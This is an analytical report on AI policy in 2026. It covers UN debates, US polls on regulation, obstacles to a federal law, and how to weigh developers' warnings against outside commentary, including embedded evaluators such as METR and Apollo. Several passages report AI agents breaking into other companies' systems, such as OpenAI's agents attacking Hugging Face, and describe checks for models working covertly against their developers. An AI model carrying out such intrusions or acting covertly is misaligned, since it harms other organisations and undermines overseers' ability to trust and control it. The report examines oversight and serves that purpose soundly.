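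Neither reply, as reported, disputes that AI is dangerous, so talks about safety remain possible. But the replies show a difficulty in Amodei's plan, which asks China to coordinate with democratic countries while those countries try to keep Chinese developers behind. Beijing might demand looser chip controls in return for a slowdown, but Congress is moving to tighten them.

World leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations in the week of 21 September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) is an account of the week from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter rules than most of the speakers proposed. On the Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Presidents Emmanuel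 Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council on the Wednesday. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. A declaration by 22 of the UN's 193 members cannot impose such obligations, and neither Finland nor Norway has a leading frontier developer to regulate.

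*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants states to agree on international principles first, and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A domestic statute could bind Google DeepMind, an advanced AI developer based in Britain, sooner than any G20 agreement could.

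Before the appeals, the European Union already had a binding AI law that included a duty to report serious incidents, so Macron and Stubb were speaking for countries with more regulation than the United States. The scope of that duty is still uncertain, so Europe's more immediate task may be to make its existing rules clear enough to enforce.

### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters ask at least three questions about AI: whether it is moving too fast, whether the government should regulate it more, and whether anyone should slow or stop it. The answers differ enough that a majority on one question does not imply a majority on another.

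The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development on 24–28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

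The September appeals had little to do with that result. In February, 63% of adults already said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Another 16% were not sure, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Without the unsure respondents, Pew's figure rises to 75%, so concern may not have grown at all. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said AI was advancing too fast, but this does not show that as many people thought Washington was doing too little.

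The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 US adults whether "the government has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI. In interviews between 16 June and 19 July, 68% said too little and 8% said too much, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (58%) said too little. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so respondents could not have known about the agents' role when they answered.

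By October, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its figure is close to Annenberg's. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and industry to regulate AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for a Harvard centre wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

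Support for slowing AI development is smaller. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing it would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. The rest, nearly a third, were unsure or did not answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Very few people want AI stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most thought the United States needed AI to compete and must develop it faster than China, and that they preferred slowing down to stopping completely. A respondent could oppose stopping all AI and still support a ban on superintelligence, which would not affect chatbots or medical software. The CBS result is therefore little evidence of how voters view the Sanders–Casar bill's central ban, though it is more useful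 for judging how they might react if the bill's pause lasted for years.

People may also answer differently when they have to choose between two goals. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. CBS let respondents want both. A politician could quote either poll accurately and still mislead, because a slowdown that handed China the lead would force a choice that many people would rather avoid.

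Americans are more divided over international limits on AI than over domestic ones. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 77% of 1,002 registered voters interviewed in May called federal regulation extremely or very urgent. Only 51% wanted to coordinate it with other countries, while 49% wanted the United States to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and a similar share of Republicans opposed it.

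### Why public concern has not produced a federal law

Congress delayed partly because the House was in recess until November and few legislators start complicated bills just before an election. But it had also failed to act for years before that. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, recall that several bipartisan AI bills stalled after 2023, when Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI. They blame the secrecy because it kept the public from learning why rules were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Secrecy is a weak explanation for the delay in 2026, when the incidents were public and the companies themselves were asking for a law.

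Voters may agree with regulation without caring much about it. Days before the election, HR NEWS (2026) wrote in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Afterwards, 56% told an exit poll that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor. Both findings could be right if many of those voters were thinking about data centres, which affect electricity bills and neighbourhoods. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Annenberg's figures are consistent with this explanation. Between its spring and summer surveys, opposition to a data centre nearby rose by 12 points, while the share who thought the government had done too little on AI rose by an insignificant 2.5 points.

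A legislator can therefore satisfy many worried voters by opposing a data centre, without supporting any rule on frontier models. Neither party has much to gain from the wider issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. People can want more regulation and still expect it to be bad, so politicians get less credit for passing it.

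Industry money is a popular explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. According to an analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, the two biggest networks of AI political committees spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries and defeated one of the candidates they had targeted. They largely withdrew once they saw how unpopular the technology was, putting only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Industry money did not prevent the election of a Congress that is more willing to regulate, though it can still influence which bills reach a vote.

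The dispute over state laws is a more direct obstacle. Technology companies want one federal standard that replaces the states' rules, while many supporters of regulation will accept a federal law only as a minimum. Illinois, for example, will require an outside audit every year from 2028. If Congress required one every two years, developers could follow that schedule everywhere if the federal law replaced state rules, but would still need an annual audit in Illinois if it set a minimum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan changed her bill to set a federal minimum on 19 November.

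A federal AI law would lose some votes if it overrode state laws and others if it left them in place. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, and in June 2026 a group of 203 state legislators opposed a three-year freeze in a House draft bill. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argues that conflicting rules could drive smaller companies out of some states. Keith (2026) reports a possible compromise in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave states little reason to add more. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as child safety and fraud with the states. A law limited to frontier models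 could satisfy both Butler and Fiefia.

Fiefia's own bill shows how much the president's opposition matters. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a Utah House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters do not seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, though many issues affect primaries.

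Most bills need 60 votes to get through the US Senate, so the Democrats will have to win over at least four Republicans even if they stay united. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate when everyone votes. The bills on audits and incident reporting might attract four Republican senators, but there is no sign in the current list of sponsors that any AI bill could attract 11. A federal AI law before 2029 therefore probably depends on changing Trump's mind or attaching the measure to a bill he wants to sign.

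## How much weight developers' statements deserve against outside commentary

Legislators who want to regulate frontier AI learn much of what they know about its dangers from the companies that build it. Those companies have information that nobody else has, but they can gain or lose billions of dollars depending on what people believe about their models. Outside commentators, meaning people and organizations that make statements on AI risk or policy but do not build frontier models, usually have less money at stake and less information.

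### Reports, forecasts and policy advice

Developers have the greatest advantage over outsiders when they report what a model did, because they often hold the only records. Even then, admissions deserve more trust than reassurances. American courts sometimes accept second-hand statements when they were so damaging to the speaker that nobody would have made them without believing them. Similarly, OpenAI had no reason to falsely report that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its statement that the agents did not affect its customers' data may also be true, but it suits the company, so outsiders have more reason to check it. An honest developer can also misread its own records, as Anthropic did when it first blamed its models' intrusions mainly on operational mistakes.

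Developers see new models months before the public does, which should help them predict the next year or so. But the best guide to a forecaster's reliability is how their earlier forecasts turned out.

Developers have no special authority over what the state should do. They can explain whether a 90-day wait between models is workable. But knowing how to train a model does not tell anyone how many deaths from delayed medicines to accept in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and companies can build it safely. Only his claim about safety draws mainly on his work, and a senior colleague is less confident. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence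 and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

### What a warning is worth

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not real. To update a belief, one writes it as odds and multiplies:

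odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is seriously dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a company would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, because warnings also attract attention and recruits. A warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. All the numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

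| What the company does | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Gives no warning | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Does something costly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |
| Does something costly that also has other benefits | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 18% |

Economists call such an expensive act a costly signal. It is persuasive because a company that did not believe its own warning would seldom take on the expense. But a company can be sincere and wrong, and the probability of 0.1 has to include that possibility. Many people join AI companies because they already expect AI to become immensely powerful, so they could all be making the same mistake.

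Several warnings are also weaker evidence than they seem if they share a cause. Three independent warnings like the one in the table would raise the 10% to about 27%. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their appeals within hours of one another on 30 November. They read much of the same research and respond to one another's proposals, so their three appeals together should raise the 10% by much less.

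### Costly acts by companies and their staff

Anthropic made a real sacrifice by delaying the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, nearly half of the three-month lead that Raschka estimated American models have over the best Chinese open-weight one. But the company was about to sell shares and had good reason to avoid another incident, and it used the time to fix thousands of security problems. The delay therefore belongs nearer the bottom row of the table than the row above it.

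OpenAI's pause of its largest training run in late summer is weaker evidence about superintelligence. Its agents had just broken into another business, so it would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thought about the long-term danger. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies also suspended hacking tests after the summer's incidents, and they would have had the same reasons to do so. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. Outsiders can hardly check this because they cannot see what the company would otherwise have earned.

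Employees who criticise their own company risk their careers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that those at Anthropic had but believed they had to develop advanced AI first because nobody else would act responsibly.

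Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that many executives played down their private fears in public. This bears on the charge of hype, because a company exaggerating for publicity would be calmer in private than in public. One former employee's account proves little by itself, but others support it. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

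These insiders were not all describing the same danger. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His 10% is a personal judgement about systems that do not exist yet, so his access to current models only partly helps him estimate the risk.

Most employees have not joined such appeals. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who had by then signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter were 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Far fewer supported a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories, and none of the companies'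 leaders. The chief executive of Z.ai did sign, but a signature deserves very little weight when it doesn't change the signer's business, and his company went on to publish the open-weight model that refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks.

Employees' silence is hard to interpret if they think they will lose their jobs for speaking out. OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, around the start of October. They say the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and it denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that all three warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues.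 Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dispute alone could discourage others from speaking, so a lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### The charge of self-interest

The charge that Anthropic frightens people for commercial gain dates back to at least October 2025, when David Sacks accused Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology. He also quoted a safety commentator who accepted that Anthropic's staff believed their warnings but thought this made the company hypocritical for continuing to build what it feared.

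People who honestly believe a warning still have a conflict of interest if they benefit from it, because the benefit may make them less willing to question it.

One possible benefit is publicity. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that predictions of imminent AGI were free advertising for the companies and helped persuade governments that they needed the technology. He thinks campaigners also contributed to this by spreading the same predictions while trying to slow AI down.

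In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might use it to produce misleading news and spam in bulk. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of such warnings have cited the episode ever since as an example of hype. It shows that a developer can overestimate a danger, but misuse may also fail to occur because people took precautions. GPT-2 could not have broken into computer systems, whereas the warnings of 2026 followed intrusions into real companies.

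Anthropic's share offering is a more recent reason to be suspicious of developers' statements. The company raised $81.3 billion in November, and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic had told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute objected that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while promoting it to investors as a competitive advantage, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

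The two messages are compatible, because a process can be both profitable and dangerous. The filing is good evidence that the process is real, since investors can sue a company that misleads them. But it also shows that Anthropic would lose something by slowing down, so its judgement of how much slowing is necessary deserves less trust than its statement that the process has begun.

Anthropic has also dropped an earlier promise. In its 2023 safety policy, it committed not to train or release a model above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if its competitors went ahead. It may have abandoned that commitment in February 2026 because it had become inconvenient, or because stopping alone seemed pointless while rivals carried on. Either way, a promise to stop is a strong signal of a company's intentions only while others expect the company to keep it. Amodei's present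 assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely therefore carries less weight than it would have in 2025.

The evidence on whether Anthropic seeks rules that favour large companies is mixed. In 2025 it answered the accusation of regulatory capture by saying it had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from California's SB 53. Amodei also argues, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company that wanted rules only for its own benefit would be more likely to ask for such protection. But the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that researches and campaigns on AI risk, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Critics also thought a leaked Anthropic draft of federal legislation would make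 it very difficult to block a model. A company's private requests for amendments are better evidence of its aims than the essays it publishes.

People who dismiss developers' warnings as hype overlook that the warnings can also hurt the companies. The non-profits that sued five developers in November quoted company leaders on the danger. Sanders did the same in September, when he cited the fears of "the very people building this technology" in support of a ban that Amodei opposes. A company looking only for publicity would probably avoid giving its opponents such material.

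### The interests of outside voices

Outsiders have interests too, and most of them see much less.

| Source | Access to unreleased models | Funding | Interests that might affect its judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Extensive, but only by agreement | About $71 million in commitments over six months, announced in August 2026 | Needs developers to keep inviting it |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests some models before release, by agreement | British government | Needs developers' cooperation; belongs to a government that wants an international agreement |
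| Academics | Usually none | Universities and research grants, sometimes from companies | Professional reputation; past or present ties to developers |
| Campaigners, such as CAIS | Usually none | Donations and grants | Alarm can attract supporters and donors |
| Free-market institutes, such as R Street | Usually none | Donations, which may include corporate ones | Commitment to limited government |

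METR has the best access and the clearest dependence on developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies supplied their most capable internal models, with unedited chains of thought, and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR would lose its main source of evidence if developers stopped cooperating, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. But it also has a reason to be thorough, because it would lose its reputation if it missed something serious.

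AISI has a state's resources but cannot require developers to hand over their models. Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had not given Claude Mythos 5.1 to safety bodies outside the United States. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that AISI had meanwhile tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's results are therefore strong evidence about the models it receives, such as Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it confirmed. A model's absence from AISI's reports is not evidence of whether that model is dangerous.

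Money may also affect what safety organisations are willing to say about Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86: Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* calls the company's leaders roughly the sole funders of the AI safety field and argues that researchers avoid criticising them for fear of losing grants and jobs. "Sole" is too strong, since the British government funds one of the field's largest institutions. But Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so their potential influence is growing. If a safety group depends on their money, its criticism of Anthropic deserves more weight than it otherwise would, and its praise deserves less.

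Academics and free-market institutes rarely see unreleased models, but they do not need to see them to judge whether a licensing law would shut out start-ups or give officials too much power. On these questions, a think tank's argument deserves as much attention as a developer's. But a think tank's general commitments help predict its answer. R Street, for example, would probably oppose state ownership of AI companies whatever the latest tests showed, so its opposition is little evidence of how dangerous the models are.

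Some outside critics think the debate focuses on the wrong dangers. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, says Anthropic has concentrated on distant catastrophes and neglected present harms such as chatbots' ordinary errors. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes her describing the company's reputation as a "veneer of safety". Her criticism of Anthropic's priorities could be right even if the catastrophic risks are real.

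### "Anthropic is not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published a short declaration that the company was "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. The declaration had at least 80 signatories at first and more than 1,000 within a week.

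The names on the letter are impressive but not very informative. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist, neither of whom has any special knowledge of Claude. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the letter criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. It also lists Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Verdon and a supporter of a ban could agree that Anthropic's behaviour does not match its image and still disagree about what it should do instead.

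Some signatories have commercial connections. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which was in talks in October about becoming one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, has advised xAI for a nominal salary. CAIS also organised the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed it, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023).

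Most of the accusations can be judged without relying on anyone's reputation. Anybody can compare the versions of Anthropic's safety policy and read its filing to investors, and METR's finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before supports the claim that it is accelerating. The lobbying charge needs more evidence than a short statement can give. The signatories also do not show that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI or xAI, which is the comparison investors, customers and job applicants would usually want to make.

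### Whose forecasts were accurate

Developers have predicted AI capabilities well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the results of the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

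The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted such progress, and Marcus had dismissed his prediction as "pure fantasy".

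Todd has a stake in the result, because he argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030 and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he also reports his own misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a milder picture, based on another set of forecasts. The median forecast for a difficult mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were also close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That miss matters for policy because hacking is the ability behind both the July incident and the fears about misuse.

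Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been less successful. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people in the industry correctly predicted that AI would improve very quickly, but that the economic transformation they expected has not appeared. Todd agrees that large effects on output and employment had not arrived by October, though he and most other forecasters had not expected them so soon.

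Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most prominent outside critics, made a similar mistake. In 2016 he predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports his explanation that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had based his picture of the profession on one former student who never talked to patients. Hinton estimates that regulators have since approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans, so he was much more accurate about the technology than about the job. His error does not support Townhall's conclusion that legislators should leave AI alone, because an expert who misjudges the effects of a technology can underestimate a danger as easily as exaggerate it.

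A forecast of catastrophe combines both types of prediction. Amodei's fear of an internet-wide botnet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026 depends partly on how well agents will be able to hack, a subject on which company leaders have been fairly reliable. If Todd's rule applied, agents might gain the necessary ability between March 2027 and September 2029. But the forecast also depends on how well developers and defenders respond, and nobody has a good record of predicting that, because nothing comparable has happened.

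### Who persuades the public and the press

The most persuasive speaker is not always the most reliable. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources. Students who trusted the source changed their minds more often, but the difference had largely disappeared four weeks later, when many no longer connected the argument with its source.

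Speakers can also be more persuasive when they argue against their own apparent interest. Elaine Walster and colleagues found in 1966 that a convicted criminal persuaded students much better when he called for stronger courts than when he called for weaker ones. A chief executive who asks for limits on his own industry may have the same advantage, even if some of those limits would benefit his company. These experiments were not about AI, and they measured persuasion, not accuracy.

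Huamani reports that when Coxon resigned, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Sanders responded the next day by promising his bill. However, respondents to the Navigator poll trusted independent experts most, so the public does not simply prefer insiders.

Press coverage can favour one type of danger as well as one type of speaker. IT Brew described an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center in 2023, which found that the media paid disproportionate attention to existential risk compared with more immediate problems such as inequality. That finding predates the intrusions of 2026, which gave journalists real events to report.

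### How embedded evaluators check a company's word

An embedded evaluator can look for the records that would prove a company wrong. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will examine claims at OpenAI, including the claim that no model has tried to work covertly against its developers while the company was using it internally. Apollo can study unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and behaviour that the monitors flagged, question some of the researchers, and run its own tests. It will then publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not answer.

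Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that such a claim is true. If a thorough evaluator would confirm a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, a confirmation would raise the reader's belief to 82%. If the evaluator had so little access that it would confirm a false claim 60% of the time, and a true one still 90% of the time, a confirmation would raise that belief only to 60%. These numbers are invented too, but they show why the terms of access matter as much as the evaluator's verdict.

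Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the promise of employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, but Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

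Other evaluators have weaker terms, as the table shows.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Covert misbehaviour, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
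| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learned from rewards | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

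On 12 September, Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access. But the evaluators at OpenAI cannot read Slack, the messaging system its staff use, and may talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules and keeps its commitments.

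Conversations with staff matter because records contain only what somebody thought to record. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions. This would be better than saying nothing, but readers would still have to guess what had happened.

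Redaction creates a similar problem. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, although both had endorsed evaluators' editorial independence the month before. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denies seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But details of how a company trains and monitors a model can be both trade secrets and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

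METR's persistence in investigating the Hugging Face attack got it a more complete set of transcripts. The planned two-day visit grew to six days, and the transcripts arrived only on the third trip, after the investigators had noticed gaps in the data. An evaluator with permanent access could have looked for the missing records itself.

Each company still chooses its own evaluators, which allows the "evaluator shopping" that Anthropic itself warns about. The company and the evaluator also agree on what to examine, so a company can send even a strict evaluator to study a subject unlikely to embarrass it. This makes favourable reports less convincing and unfavourable ones more so. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is especially credible because Anthropic had invited METR in and had little to gain from critics reading it. A developer that dislikes such a finding can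 decline to renew the agreement unless a law gives a public body the power to appoint evaluators and settle disputes over redactions.
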